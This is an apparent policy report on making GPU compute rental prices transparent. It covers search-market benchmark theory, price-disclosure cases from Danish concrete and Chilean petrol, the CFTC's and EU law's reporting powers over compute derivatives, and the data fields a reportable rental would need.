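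Most of these results measure a dealer's margin, which limits what a compute regulator can learn from them. A bond dealer resells bonds it bought from other investors. A neocloud mostly rents out its own hardware, so its price has to cover chips, power and debt. The closest equivalents to bond dealers in the compute market are brokers and companies that resell capacity.

Suppose Harbour Biotech had rented its 64 H100s at $2.60 per GPU-hour from a reseller that kept 26 cents of that. Cutting the reseller's margin by 18.5% would save Harbour about 5 cents per GPU-hour, or $27,000 on a contract of $1.46 million. A regulator who promised 18.5% off the rental price would be misreading the bond studies, because their 18.5% figure is a reduction in margins.

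### Why knowing the going price helps a buyer

A theoretical model suggests that published prices could also reduce the margins of sellers who own their hardware. In *Benchmarks in Search Markets* (Duffie, Dworczak and Zhu, 2017), buyers contact sellers one at a time. Some buyers can compare every seller without losing time or money, while the rest lose some with each enquiry. All the sellers have the same cost, which they know and the buyers don't. In the basic model, a benchmark is an announcement of that cost.

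An example with invented numbers illustrates the model. Two neoclouds can each supply a GPU-hour for $2.00. A start-up would pay up to $4.00, and each enquiry costs it the equivalent of 20 cents per GPU-hour in staff time and delay. Half of all buyers can get both quotes for free. Without a benchmark, the start-up knows only that the sellers' cost is between $2.00 and $4.00, with every value equally likely.

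Suppose first that someone publishes the $2.00 cost. The highest price the start-up should accept is

highest acceptable price = c + s / (1 − α)

where c is the sellers' cost and s is the cost of an enquiry. The term α is a number between 0 and 1 that grows when more of the buyers find searching expensive. With two sellers and half the buyers searching for free, α is half the natural logarithm of 3, or about 0.55. The start-up should therefore refuse anything above $2.44. The sellers can work this out too, so they quote between $2.15 and $2.44, with an average of $2.24. At $2.44 the start-up is indifferent, because it could spend 20 cents on another enquiry and expect a quote of $2.24.

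Without the published cost, the start-up can't tell whether a quote of $3.90 comes from a greedy seller or GPU-hours are expensive everywhere, in which case another enquiry would waste 20 cents. In the model it accepts any price up to $4.00, which is what a GPU-hour is worth to it. The sellers know this and quote between $2.67 and $4.00, with an average of $3.10. The start-up pays 86 cents more per GPU-hour because it doesn't know the going rate, or about $480,000 for 64 chips over a year.

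A benchmark helps buyers most when sellers have a lot of room to overcharge because their costs are low and buyers don't know it. If the sellers' cost were $3.50 instead of $2.00, a benchmark would lower the average quote only from $3.77 to $3.74.

Benchmarks can also bring in buyers who stay out of a market because they expect to be overcharged. When sellers' costs differ, a benchmark helps buyers recognise an inefficient seller and look for another. But Duffie and colleagues find cases in which a benchmark makes buyers and sellers worse off overall, typically when the market was working fairly well without one.

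Their model is also relevant to whether private indexes will be enough. Sellers often gain from a benchmark because extra customers can make up for lower margins, and efficient sellers can use it to drive out higher-cost rivals. That may be why Hydra Host was willing to give Ornn its data. The largest sellers have less to gain. The CFTC is still asking how concentrated supply is, but Semafor calls compute an oligopoly and quotes Don Wilson, founder of the trading firm DRW, as saying that hyperscalers "benefit from opaque pricing and kind of bundled pricing". DRW backs a GPU index, so Wilson has a financial interest, but his claim would help explain why the largest contracts are missing from private indexes.

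The model may overstate the benefits of publishing prices, for two reasons. First, it assumes that the benchmark reveals sellers' costs. This roughly holds in finance, where the benchmark is often the price at which dealers trade with each other. The closest figure in compute would be the wholesale rate that hyperscalers pay neoclouds. An average of what small customers pay includes the sellers' margins, so it is less useful for bargaining. Second, the model's sellers set their prices once, without seeing each other's offers. Real sellers compete for one contract after another, and they can read the published prices too.

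### The Danish concrete case

In October 1993, Denmark's competition authority tried to lower the price of ready-mixed concrete by publishing price data. The two leading firms, Unicon and 4K, posted nearly identical list prices and gave customers private discounts averaging 25% to 31%. The authority thought builders would bargain harder if they could see the real prices. It collected invoices from 18 plants in three regions and published each plant's name, list price, average price and the average of its five lowest prices. The figures were usually three months old.

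Between January and October 1994, average prices for the two grades of concrete rose by 19%, while consumer prices rose by 1.9%. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) looks most closely at four plants around the city of Aarhus. The authority published January's prices on 8 April and April's prices on 5 July. Between April and July, prices at the four plants rose by 20% to 25%. Plants that had charged up to 30% more or less than the local average ended up within about 2% to 4% of it, and the deepest discounts disappeared.

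Albaek and colleagues considered whether demand or costs could explain the price increase. Construction was recovering, and concrete production grew by almost 20% in 1994. But output was still below its 1991 level, and in 1987 the industry had produced over 50% more while using only about 41% of its capacity. Wages and energy prices hardly changed, and cement, the main ingredient, became cheaper. Prices also rose less in Copenhagen, where the sample covered only half the region's plants, and in northern Jutland, where each plant may have had a local monopoly. Publication should have mattered less in both regions.

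The study has weaknesses. It has no prices from before January 1994, because the authority refused to release them, and no comparison region where prices went unpublished. A recovering market might explain part of the increase, but it does not easily explain why rivals' prices converged so quickly. The authority itself seems to have been persuaded. It stopped publishing in December 1996, noting that list and actual prices had moved closer only because actual prices had risen.

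Before publication, Danish sellers gave private discounts similar in size to those Compute Desk found in GPU rentals. Publication closed the gap between list and actual prices by raising actual prices to list prices.

### How published prices help sellers coordinate

A few sellers can keep prices high without meeting if each expects the others to retaliate when it undercuts them. Economists call this tacit collusion. Secret discounts undermine it because a seller that wins customers quietly has little to fear from its rivals, but publishing trades makes those discounts visible.

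Suppose Northgate and one rival each rent out 10,000 GPUs at $3.00 an hour, at a cost of $2.00. Each makes a profit of $10,000 an hour. Northgate then privately offers new customers a price of $2.80 and rents out another 5,000 GPUs, which adds $4,000 an hour to its profit. When the rival finds out, it starts a price war. For three months both companies charge $2.20 and make $2,000 an hour, which is $8,000 less than they made originally. The discount therefore pays only if it stays hidden for more than six months, which it might under confidential one-year contracts. If a public body published each company's prices every quarter, Northgate would do better to keep charging $3.00.

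Reports can have this effect even when they are slow, as three-month-old figures did in Aarhus, but they must be credible. Albaek and colleagues argue that the concrete makers' trade association had not circulated prices itself because a firm giving secret discounts would also lie about them, and the association had no cheap way to check. A compulsory system with audited reports solves that problem, which makes the reports credible enough to support a reference price, but also a cartel.

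Disclosure may also have raised prices on American railways. Albaek and colleagues cite two studies that found grain freight rates rose after Congress required railways to disclose the terms of individual contracts.

### Chilean petrol and the buyers who looked

Publication can also start a price war if enough buyers use the information, because a seller that publicly cuts its price wins customers immediately and may not care that its rivals have noticed. Luco (2018), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, tested which of the two effects was stronger among Chilean petrol stations.

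From March 2012, Chile's government made petrol stations post their prices on a public website within 15 minutes of any change at the pump. The rule began in the Santiago region and reached the whole country by July, so Luco could compare areas where it already applied with areas where it did not yet apply. Station-level margins, the gap between the wholesale and retail price, rose by about 9% on average, or 6.5 pesos a litre. All four big brands raised their margins by similar amounts.

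Margins rose by about 12% in the poorest areas and fell by 4% in the richest. Luco used phone app records of where people looked up prices, and found that these searches explained the pattern better than income did. Stations gained from watching each other's prices where few people searched, but competition outweighed that gain where many did.

The comparison relies mostly on five months when the website was spreading, and on only four groups of regions. But when Luco left out each city in turn, the rise stayed between 8% and 11%. Luco roughly estimates that the average station made an extra $27,000 in 2013. A driver who always found the cheapest station nearby would have saved between $8 and $38 a year.

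Price disclosure has helped buyers in some other markets and hurt them in others. Luco cites Italian motorways, where signs showing nearby stations' prices reduced margins by 20%, and Israeli supermarkets, where prices fell several months after being posted online. The Italian signs may have worked because drivers saw them without having to search. In Perth, Australia, petrol stations had to announce the next day's prices. They took twelve years to learn to use the system to coordinate, so a regulator that checked for harm after one year would have missed it.

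Taking the data away from sellers may not restore competition either. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023) studied petrol retailers that had been sharing detailed prices. Competition weakened after an antitrust settlement cut off one retailer's access to the data. A firm that can't see its rivals' prices can't respond to their cuts, and this apparently made it easier for all the retailers to keep prices high. This is a reason for caution about price data that only some sellers can get, including data from expensive subscriptions.

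### Which of these markets compute resembles

The hyperscalers look most like the Danish concrete makers. The three largest earn about 61% of worldwide cloud revenue, post their prices, and give large customers private discounts. Publishing each company's average discount, as Denmark did, would be the riskiest form of transparency. Removing the names would help little if only three companies could have made the deal.

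Compute markets differ from the concrete market, mostly in ways that make coordination harder. Few firms enter or leave the concrete business, whereas the cloud market gained a sizeable new seller, SpaceX, in 2026. A single contract with an AI lab can be worth tens of billions of dollars, so a seller might be willing to start a price war to win one. Hyperscalers also bundle chips with storage, software and support, which makes a rival's GPU price hard to work out. And AI labs have the staff to compare offers, so they probably need published prices less than any other buyers do.

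The risk of coordination also depends on spare capacity. Danish plants had plenty, so each could threaten to take the others' customers. A hyperscaler with no free GPUs can't undercut anyone or punish a rival that does, and its prices will be high without any coordination. Coordination would become a danger if the building boom later left data centres half empty. Buyers' best hope of lower prices would then be secret discounts, which published prices might discourage.

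Neoclouds are closer to the sellers in Duffie and colleagues' model. There are dozens of them, their costs differ, and a small customer has to spend days collecting quotes. They undercut one another until late 2025 with no published record of deals, which suggests they were not coordinating then. A start-up that could look up recent one-year H100 prices would probably bargain better, and an efficient neocloud might welcome the closer attention to price.

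But national market shares can hide local concentration. Denmark's four largest concrete makers had 57% of the country's market in 1987, while the average share of the largest firm within 20 kilometres of a plant was about 70%. Similarly, a customer that needs 5,000 connected B300s in Europe next month may find only two neoclouds with chips to offer, and those two would learn a lot from a published price in that category. The benefits of publication are therefore greatest for common chips in small and medium quantities, where many neoclouds compete.

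Open marketplaces already provide most of the benefit of reporting. A renter on Vast.ai can compare offers on one screen, and Duffie and colleagues note that a benchmark adds almost nothing when buyers can see the best prices available to them. Marketplace users also search before every rental, like the buyers whose searching held down prices at Chilean petrol stations. Publishing completed deals would still show whether people pay the listed prices, which Wong's data could not, and make it harder for a seller to move an index with offers that nobody accepts. The risk of collusion seems low for common chips, but it would be higher for a scarce chip if two or three hosts owned most of the supply.

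These judgements rest on rough impressions of who competes with whom, because no public source gives sellers' shares by chip, region and contract length. Confidential reports could supply those shares before any data became public. FINRA collected reports of trades in all eligible bonds but published only some, so it could widen publication in stages and researchers could measure the results. Denmark published prices from all 18 plants at once, which left outside researchers with no earlier figures for comparison.

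## Finding the legal authority to require reports

Neither American law nor EU financial law requires the parties to an ordinary GPU rental to report it to a market regulator, but both require reports of derivatives whose payoff depends on rental prices. A government that wanted regular reports of the rentals themselves, even confidential reports, would mostly need new legislation, although American agencies could get some of the data under existing powers.

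| Instrument | Does US law require a report? | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rental | No | Nobody | Nothing |
| Forward (a rental agreed now that starts later) | No, if the parties intend real delivery | Nobody | Nothing |
| Swap on a rental index | Yes | A swap data repository, for the CFTC | Price and approximate size, without names |
| Listed future | Yes | The exchange, and the CFTC for large positions | Prices and trading volumes |
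| Event contract on a rental price | Yes | The exchange and the CFTC | Prices on the exchange |

### Ordinary rentals

The Commodity Exchange Act, the main American law on futures and swaps, defines commodities broadly to include farm products, other goods, and "all services, rights, and interests" in which people trade futures now or may later. Cahill's *The Basis of Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the compute market, concludes that a GPU-hour fits this definition comfortably. The CFTC's request for comment also calls compute a commodity.

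That status brings rentals under the Act's bans on fraud and manipulation, but not under its reporting rules. Section 6(c) prohibits manipulation in connection with the sale of any commodity in interstate commerce. Section 9 makes it a crime to knowingly send out false market reports that tend to affect a commodity's price. Suppose Northgate told an index publisher that it had rented out H100s at $3.40 per GPU-hour when the real price was $2.60. The CFTC could investigate, subpoena Northgate's contracts and seek a penalty. But these powers don't let it require all neoclouds to file all their contracts weekly.

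The CFTC can also learn about rentals from companies that trade futures. Under 17 CFR 18.05, a trader with a large enough futures position must keep records of its dealings in the underlying commodity and give them to the CFTC on request. A neocloud that hedged heavily with GPU futures might therefore have to show the CFTC its rental contracts, but the rule would not apply to a hyperscaler that never traded futures.

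The CFTC could get more regular data by attaching conditions to new derivatives, because the Act lets it prescribe the terms on which an exchange may list a contract. In its request, the CFTC asks whether an exchange should have an information-sharing arrangement with every marketplace and compute provider whose prices the index uses. Requiring these arrangements is probably the quickest way to obtain rental data without going to Congress, but it depends on the sellers' cooperation. A hyperscaler could avoid the requirement by giving the index publisher nothing, and a neocloud that now shares its prices voluntarily might stop.

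For a one-off study, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has stronger powers. Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets it order companies to answer detailed questions about their business even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic about their AI partnerships, which include large cloud contracts. A similar order could produce the missing figures on sellers' shares by chip, region and contract length. Those figures would show the market at only one moment, so they could help a rule-maker design a reporting system but couldn't replace ongoing reports.

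### Forwards and the line between them and swaps

Suppose Harbour Biotech signs a contract in December for 64 H100s that Northgate will provide from June. This is a forward, a sale agreed now for delivery later. The Act excludes forwards from its rules on futures, and from its definition of a swap if the parties intend physical settlement. Neither company has to report the deal.

Cahill lists the facts that matter in deciding whether a contract is a forward, whatever the parties call it: whether both parties can deliver and intend to, the delivery terms, whether the deal involves leverage or margin, and whether it has a genuine commercial purpose. For compute, delivery should mean giving the customer exclusive access to chips that the customer can verify match the contract. If the contract let Northgate pay Harbour the difference between the agreed price and June's market price instead of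 providing any chips, it would look much more like a swap. The companies could still agree later to settle in cash, but they would ordinarily have to negotiate that separately.

Since 2010, the CFTC has been able to apply its stricter futures rules to some commodity deals with small (retail) customers, according to K&L Gates' *Lack Of "Clarity" Leads To CFTC Rulemaking Efforts* (2026). The deal must involve margin, leverage or financing from the seller, and it is exempt if the seller delivers within 28 days. Other exceptions include one for sellers who can deliver and buyers who can take delivery as part of their business. That exception would probably cover a small start-up that put down a 10% deposit on GPUs for next summer, so the rules would mainly apply to people speculating on GPU time they could not use.

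The exclusion for forwards leaves a large gap, because long reservations make up most of the market's value and many start months after the parties sign. The CFTC and SEC could move the boundary a little by interpreting the exclusion more narrowly or more widely, but only Congress can remove it. In 2026 the two agencies jointly asked for comments on the definition of a swap, and SIFMA and ISDA (2026), two trade associations for financial firms, replied in August.

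### Swaps on a rental index

In a swap on a rental index, one party pays a fixed price and the other pays the index price. Suppose Harbour rents its 64 H100s at a rate that changes every month and wants to protect itself against an increase. It agrees with a dealer to pay a fixed $2.60 per GPU-hour on 46,720 GPU-hours a month. If the index averages $3.00 in March, the dealer pays Harbour 40 cents per GPU-hour, or $18,688 in total.

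In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the parties to a swap to send its details to a swap data repository, and requires regulators to make price data public. Part 45 of the CFTC's regulations governs the confidential reports, and Part 43 governs what the repository publishes. Firms may have to fill in as many as 128 data fields for a single swap, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Joint Request for Comment on Swap and Security-Based Swap Data Reporting* (2026).

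In May 2026 FalconX, a trading firm, announced what it described as the first privately negotiated swap on the price of compute. The swap was with Robert Leshner, founder of Superstate, and used Ornn's H100 index. Cahill notes that FalconX did not disclose the contract's fixed price, size or length. Part 43 is supposed to make such prices public whether or not a company announces them.

As with futures, even a complete public record of swaps would not reveal the rentals themselves, because Harbour's fixed price of $2.60 reflects only what the dealer expects the index to do. Readers may also struggle to tell which index a published swap uses, since the standard product codes the industry adopted in 2024 cover swaps on interest rates, currencies, credit and shares, but not commodities.

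The reporting rules may soon require less. The CFTC and SEC are asking which data fields have little practical use and whether publishing trades makes trading harder or reveals who made a deal. They also concede that the system's complexity may have made its data less accurate.

CME, DTCC Data Repository and KOR Reporting (2026), which run trade repositories, want simpler rules on when to publish swaps. Repositories must normally publish a swap as soon as is technologically practicable, but the many exceptions depend on the swap's type, its size, where it was traded and whether it must go through a clearing house. For swaps negotiated away from an exchange or similar platform, the three firms propose a delay of one hour if the swap must go through a clearing house and 24 hours if it need not. A compute swap like Harbour's would have the 24-hour delay.

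The repositories have to build and maintain the software for all these exceptions, so they benefit from simpler rules. But a day's delay would do little harm in this market, since most long rentals take much longer than that to negotiate, and it would make a large swap somewhat harder to trace to its owner. The repositories also ask the agencies to consider not publishing trades in products that add little to price discovery, and point out that Canada already excludes some types of swap from publication. This suggestion could matter more, because there are so few compute swaps that they might meet that test.

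### Futures, perpetuals and event contracts

Exchange-traded futures are more transparent than swaps because the exchange routinely publishes prices and volumes. Under the terms in CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026), traders could buy or sell futures on GPU rental prices for each of the next 36 months. Harbour would need 64 contracts a month to hedge its rental. Traders could also negotiate blocks of five or more contracts privately, but would have to report them to the exchange within 15 minutes. At the mid-October transaction price of $2.74, five contracts represent only about $10,000 of H100 rentals, so traders could agree even small hedges privately before reporting them.

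A start-up could learn more about future rental costs from a 36-month series of futures prices than it can now, but the series would not extend as far as the four- and five-year contracts for the largest clusters.

A perpetual future never expires, and its legal status is in dispute. CME is suing the CFTC for approving a bitcoin perpetual as a future in May 2026. CME and other established exchanges say that perpetuals are swaps, which face tougher reporting requirements (Reuters, *Trump's 'perps' push alarms Wall Street*). These exchanges compete with the firms that offer perpetuals, so they would benefit from stricter rules. By late November, both sides had asked the judge to decide the case without a trial (Keely, 2026, *CME, CFTC Vie For Win In Bitcoin Perpetuals Fight*). If CME wins, a perpetual on GPU prices would probably come under Parts 43 and 45 as well.

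An event contract pays out if a specified event happens, for example if the H200 rental index ends the month above $3. National Law Review's *CFTC Finalizes Event-Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026) describes a final CFTC rule of 23 November that changes reporting for many of these contracts. The rule covers certain event contracts for which traders put up the full amount they could lose. Exchanges, brokers and clearing firms will report them under Parts 15 to 18, the rules for futures, instead of Parts 43 and 45. Some requirements take effect 60 days after formal publication and others in the second half of 2027 or later.

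In October 2026 the CFTC halted the listing of contracts on rare football scores and questioned whether they were swaps. National Law Review's *Not So Fast* (2026) reports that the agency wanted a more specific account of the financial, economic or commercial consequences of such a score. An exchange could much more easily give such an account for GPU prices.

### The CFTC's request for comment

The CFTC published its request on 21 August 2026 and accepted comments until 20 October. The agency's chairman, Michael Selig, called it a "first step" towards clear rules for American compute markets (quoted in Markets Media, *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing Compute Derivatives*, 2026). The request itself is narrower, dealing with the listing of derivatives and proposing no rules, as the lawyers Larsen, Littman and colleagues point out in *Great Question. Let's Break It Down* (2026). The law firm Sidley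 expects the agency to follow the request with regulation of compute derivatives (*CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts*, 2026).

The CFTC has preliminarily found that compute may not yet have the interchangeable units, standard terms and level of trading that usually support a derivatives market. Prices vary widely, and the industry is still working out what the basic unit should be. A futures contract could be based on an hour of access to a B200 chip or on a stated number of tokens. But the CFTC notes that electricity, which is equally perishable, has large derivatives markets.

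The most important legal test is the Act's Core Principle 3, which allows an exchange to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". For a contract that settles in cash, the index price must be reliable, timely and accepted by the industry, and the underlying market should have enough trading to resist manipulation. The agency asks whether any existing compute index meets these criteria, and what it should do if none does.

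The CFTC has asked about settling contracts on data that it "may not be able to observe, verify, or surveil", and there are reasonable arguments on both sides. One argument for allowing this is that outside index publishers are common in commodity markets, and the exchange remains responsible for the contract. Cahill explains that an exchange must monitor the index and its method and have access to information about trading in the underlying market. If an exchange could inspect a sample of signed contracts at any time, the CFTC might not need to hold every contract itself.

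However, an exchange may have no legal right to see those contracts. A neocloud that signs deals privately and doesn't trade on CME has no obligation to CME. The publisher might let the exchange inspect the data it has collected, but neither could require sellers to disclose the deals they had left out. This objection seems strong for an index that draws on only a few private deals. It is weaker for an index of marketplace transactions, because a handful of platforms could supply complete records. But those platforms handle the short rentals that matter least to lenders and large buyers.

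The CFTC also asks whether a listed future would change how providers behave. A provider might stop publishing rates, or restructure its private reservations, once traders had money at stake on an index built from that data. If so, derivatives could make the rental market less transparent.

### What the responses said

The request drew more than 100 responses, according to *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that without an American futures market, price discovery could move to scattered platforms or overseas. Andrawes Bahou, chief executive of Compute Desk, told the CFTC that indexes of on-demand and short-term rentals would very likely attract manipulation, because those markets are small and cheap to influence. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported both comments in *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年*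 (2026).

Both firms have a stake in the answer. Andreessen Horowitz supports the development of compute derivatives. Compute Desk bases its index on reserved capacity, so it would gain if the CFTC rejected the on-demand index that CME plans to use. Bahou's point is still serious, because distorting the price of a few hundred GPU-hours costs much less than distorting the price of a one-year reservation, and a lender learns less about a neocloud's income from short rentals.

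Ornn's call for flexible use of existing law falls somewhere between the two. Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, also thinks the futures could be useful, but that their usefulness depends entirely on how the publisher builds the index.

According to press reports, the commenters all discuss which derivatives to allow, and none asks the government to collect rental contracts directly. But Bahou's objection and the CFTC's question both point to a lack of verified data on large private deals. Mandatory confidential reports would supply that data.

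### Where the contracts stand

金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026) reports that the CFTC had extended its review of CME's GPU futures to 9 November because the contracts raised "novel or complex" issues. The CFTC then asked for more time, and on 4 November CME agreed to wait another 60 days, until about 8 January 2027. According to 金融界, CME's letter agreed on the condition that no other regulated exchange could list a similar contract in the meantime. The CFTC also plans more meetings with index publishers.

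CME had already complained of unequal treatment in August, when its chief executive, Terry Duffy, questioned the long review because the prediction-market exchange Kalshi was already offering a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). Kalshi publishes estimates of future rental prices for the B200, H200 and A100, based on the prices of its weekly and monthly contracts.

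Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), CME's main American rival, has announced futures on Ornn's indexes and on an index from NATIVX that adjusts compute prices for regional differences in electricity prices. Architect bought a CFTC-regulated exchange to offer compute futures and options in the United States. Architect also plans a service that would let a trader exchange futures for actual GPU capacity. The trader and the capacity provider would negotiate a premium or discount for the particular cluster, which could remain private.

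| Venue | Contract | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CME | Monthly futures on Silicon Data's H100 and B200 indexes | Under CFTC review until about 8 January 2027 |
| ICE | Futures on Ornn's indexes and a NATIVX index | Announced |
| Architect (United States) | Futures and options on several GPU models | Planned, subject to review |
| Architect (Bermuda) | Perpetual futures on GPU-hours | Trading, for customers outside the United States |
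| Kalshi | Weekly and monthly contracts on GPU prices | Trading |
| Perpetuals (Cyprus) | Futures on four Compute Desk indexes | Trading, for professional members |

The Cyprus contracts are the newest. On 3 December Compute Desk (2026) announced futures on its indexes for reserved H100s, H200s, B200s and B300s, and described them as the first compute futures on an EU-regulated venue. These contracts and Architect's Bermuda exchange lend some support to Andreessen Horowitz's warning that trading would move overseas. But the announcement gives no trading volumes, and a listed contract that few people trade won't provide much information about prices.

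### How Congress handled gas and electricity

Congress faced a similar gap in energy markets. After energy traders sent false prices to the publishers of natural gas indexes, Congress used the Energy Policy Act of 2005 to add price transparency provisions to the Natural Gas Act and the Federal Power Act. These provisions cover sales in the physical markets, the kind of deal that swap rules leave out.

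The Natural Gas Act and the Federal Power Act direct the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate gas and electricity markets, to "facilitate price transparency". FERC may collect information on prices and availability from any market participant and arrange for its publication. It must first consider how much transparency private publishers already provide, and rely on them as much as possible. It can set up its own system if it finds their information inadequate. FERC must exempt participants with a very small presence in the market.

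Congress tried to prevent the problem that Danish concrete buyers had suffered. When FERC decides what to publish and when, it must try to protect customers and competition from collusion that badly timed disclosure of individual deals could encourage. It must also withhold information whose release would harm the market. A compute law could use almost the same language, and the case for doing so is stronger because compute has three very large sellers.

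FERC has used the provisions differently in the two markets. Larger gas traders file an annual form that gives their total volumes, including how much they bought and sold at index-linked prices, but doesn't list each deal. Electricity sellers file public quarterly reports of individual contracts and transactions. FERC created those reports before 2005 under its older power over electricity rates, and later used the new provision to extend them to sellers outside its normal jurisdiction.

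The annual gas form is probably the better starting point for compute. Each large seller would report how many GPU-hours it had rented out at listed, negotiated and index-linked prices. This would give a first answer to the CFTC's question about how much of the market trades at public prices, without revealing any individual customer's price. But the reports would be far too slow and coarse to help a start-up bargain.

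Choosing an agency is harder. FERC had supervised gas and electricity companies for decades when Congress gave it authority to require price reports, whereas Cahill notes that compute has no comparable disclosure duty or regulator. The CFTC is familiar with the derivatives but would need power to require routine reports from companies that don't trade them. The Commerce Department already deals with chip makers through export controls, but administering those controls differs from running a price reporting system.

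### The European energy model

The EU went further in 2011 with its Regulation on Wholesale Energy Market Integrity and Transparency (REMIT). It requires companies in wholesale gas and electricity markets to register with a national regulator and report their transactions to ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators. Each report includes the parties, product, price, quantity and time of the deal. A marketplace or another firm can file reports on a company's behalf.

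REMIT covers both physical contracts and derivatives. A company that has already reported a derivative under financial law doesn't have to report it again. Companies must report deals in standard contracts to ACER by the next working day, but have up to a month to report customized ones. The same split would suit compute, where a single H100 can be rented by the hour on standard terms but a 50-megawatt cluster needs a customized contract.

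Most of this information remains confidential. ACER shares it with national regulators and may publish parts only if readers can't work out commercially sensitive details about a company or deal. REMIT also bans manipulation and insider trading, and requires companies to disclose important information about their facilities, such as a power station breakdown. An equivalent duty for compute might require a neocloud to announce that a large cluster had gone offline.

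In energy, Congress aimed to make price information public and let FERC decide how much to collect, while the EU designed REMIT to detect abuse and limited publication. REMIT would be the closer model for a government mainly worried about favouritism or manipulation by dominant compute sellers. However, a system like it would cost more to run and would not by itself give small buyers a price to bargain with.

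### What EU law covers now

EU financial law already covers the new futures in Cyprus. MiFID II, the main law on trading venues, applies to derivatives on many underlying measures, including an index of the price of a service, so it covers a future on a GPU rental index. An ordinary right to receive a service doesn't become a financial instrument just because somebody might want to trade it, so the law normally doesn't cover the rental itself.

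A separate regulation, EMIR, requires parties to report derivatives to a trade repository, normally by the next working day. Those reports are confidential, and other rules determine which trades a venue must publish. The EU's market abuse law also prohibits supplying false information to a benchmark that determines the payout on a traded derivative. As in the United States, a regulator could therefore pursue a neocloud that lied to an index publisher, even without the power to routinely collect the neocloud's contracts.

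Compute Desk says its four indexes comply with the EU's Benchmarks Regulation. Like the voluntary IOSCO principles, that law governs index publishers and does not require neoclouds to contribute prices.

To collect rental contracts regularly, the EU would need a new law or a major extension of an existing one. REMIT can't be used as it stands because it is limited to energy. A compute version would also have to specify which deals are connected closely enough to Europe to be covered. Electricity reaches customers through a grid, but a company in Berlin can rent GPUs in Texas from a seller in Singapore. If the law covered only chips inside the EU, it would miss that deal. If it covered every European customer, regulators would have to enforce it against sellers with no European office or make the customers report instead. Congress would face the same choice if it wrote a US law.

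## Defining a reportable rental and its data fields

A law that required companies to report compute rentals would have to define a rental. A workable definition is a binding agreement in which a customer pays, with money or anything else of value, to use AI chips it does not own. A published list of AI chips would exclude rentals of ordinary web servers from reporting.

### Which deals count

The definition covers all four ways of buying that the CFTC distinguishes, but they can't all use the same form. A reserved contract has one price and a fixed number of chips, so it can have its own record. On-demand customers switch chips on and off all day, so a record for each rental would produce a huge amount of data about a price that had hardly changed. Daily totals of GPU-hours, revenue and customers for each chip type, region and price would be enough. Spot rentals could use the same totals,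 plus the day's highest and lowest prices.

Some agreements are close to the edge of the definition:

- **Tokens.** A company that pays an AI provider by the token is buying the work of a model as well as a chip, so the rule should leave these sales out. But a seller could relabel a rental as a sale of tokens. The agreement should still count if the customer brings its own model or has the chips to itself.
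- **Hosting.** A company that owns its chips and pays for space and power in somebody else's data centre is not renting compute.
- **Leased servers.** If the servers stand in the customer's own building, the lease counts, but it needs a marker. The customer pays for the electricity, so the hourly price will look low.
- **Parts of a chip.** Some providers divide a GPU among several customers. The report should give the fraction, so that nobody mistakes the price for that of a whole chip.

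### When a deal is made

The most important date is the day both companies become bound to a price. Suppose a customer signed a one-year H100 contract at $1.70 in October 2025 and planned to start using the chips in March. By March, the midpoint of SemiAnalysis's range had risen to $2.35, so a record dated that month would make the deal look 28% cheaper than the market, although the price was ordinary when the customer agreed to it. The report also needs a separate field for the start date.

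A binding contract for chips in an unfinished data centre should count as a reportable rental because the companies have agreed the price, even if the building is late. A letter of intent that either side can abandon should not count. If a customer signs general terms once and then places orders under them, each order is a separate deal.

An option to extend a rental, such as the right to a second year at $2.40, is valuable from the day the customer signs, so the original record should mention it. If the customer uses the option a year later, the new record should show when the companies agreed on the $2.40. Otherwise, readers will mistake an old price for a current one.

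### Changes, cancellations and renewals

A correction should replace the original record, while an amendment should go in a new record linked to the original. If Northgate types $26.00 instead of $2.60, nobody agreed to the wrong figure, so it should be removed. If Harbour Biotech negotiates a cut from $2.60 to $2.30 halfway through its one-year rental, both prices are real, so the original record should stay unchanged. The linked record should give the new price, its date and the 280,320 GPU-hours it covers. It should also be marked as an amendment, because a customer in the middle of a contract can't bargain as freely as one that has yet to sign.

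Cancellations should leave the original record in place as well. A neocloud that wanted to push up an index could sign a contract at $4.00 with a friendly company and cancel it the following week. If the cancellation deleted the record, a regulator would have nothing to investigate. The report should give the cancellation date and any payment for ending the contract early. The publisher can then drop the price from its averages.

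A renewal at a newly negotiated price is a new deal. An automatic rollover adds GPU-hours to the total but no new evidence about prices, so publishers should be able to tell the two apart.

### Affiliates and resold capacity

Companies in the same group may price rentals between themselves for tax or accounting reasons, so publishers should leave these deals out of market prices. A regulator still needs to see them, partly because a seller could otherwise route a cheap rental through a subsidiary.

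Smaller shareholdings are harder to deal with. An investor that owns 15% of Northgate might pay $2.10 because of its stake or because it rents ten times as many chips as Harbour. The rule could treat only companies under common control as affiliates and require a confidential note of any smaller stake above a set level. The regulator could then compare the investor's price with what other large customers pay.

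When a company rents out chips that it is itself renting, two deals cover the same chips. Suppose a neocloud rents 10,000 GPUs to a hyperscaler at $2.20, and the hyperscaler rents them to an AI lab at $2.50. Both prices are useful, but adding the two records together would count the GPUs twice. The hyperscaler's report should therefore include the neocloud's record number. If a hyperscaler pools chips from several suppliers and can't tell whose chips a customer is using, it could instead report a monthly total of the capacity it rents from others.

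### Why a chip's name is not enough

Nvidia sells the H100 in more than one version. The PCIe version, which the hardware-testing website Chips and Cheese rented, has 114 active processing blocks and draws up to 350 watts. The SXM version has 132 blocks and faster memory, and can draw 700 watts. A record that gives only "H100" could describe either, and an average of such records would change with the mix of versions. S&P Global Energy avoids this problem in its Platts assessments by specifying the SXM version of all four chips they cover.

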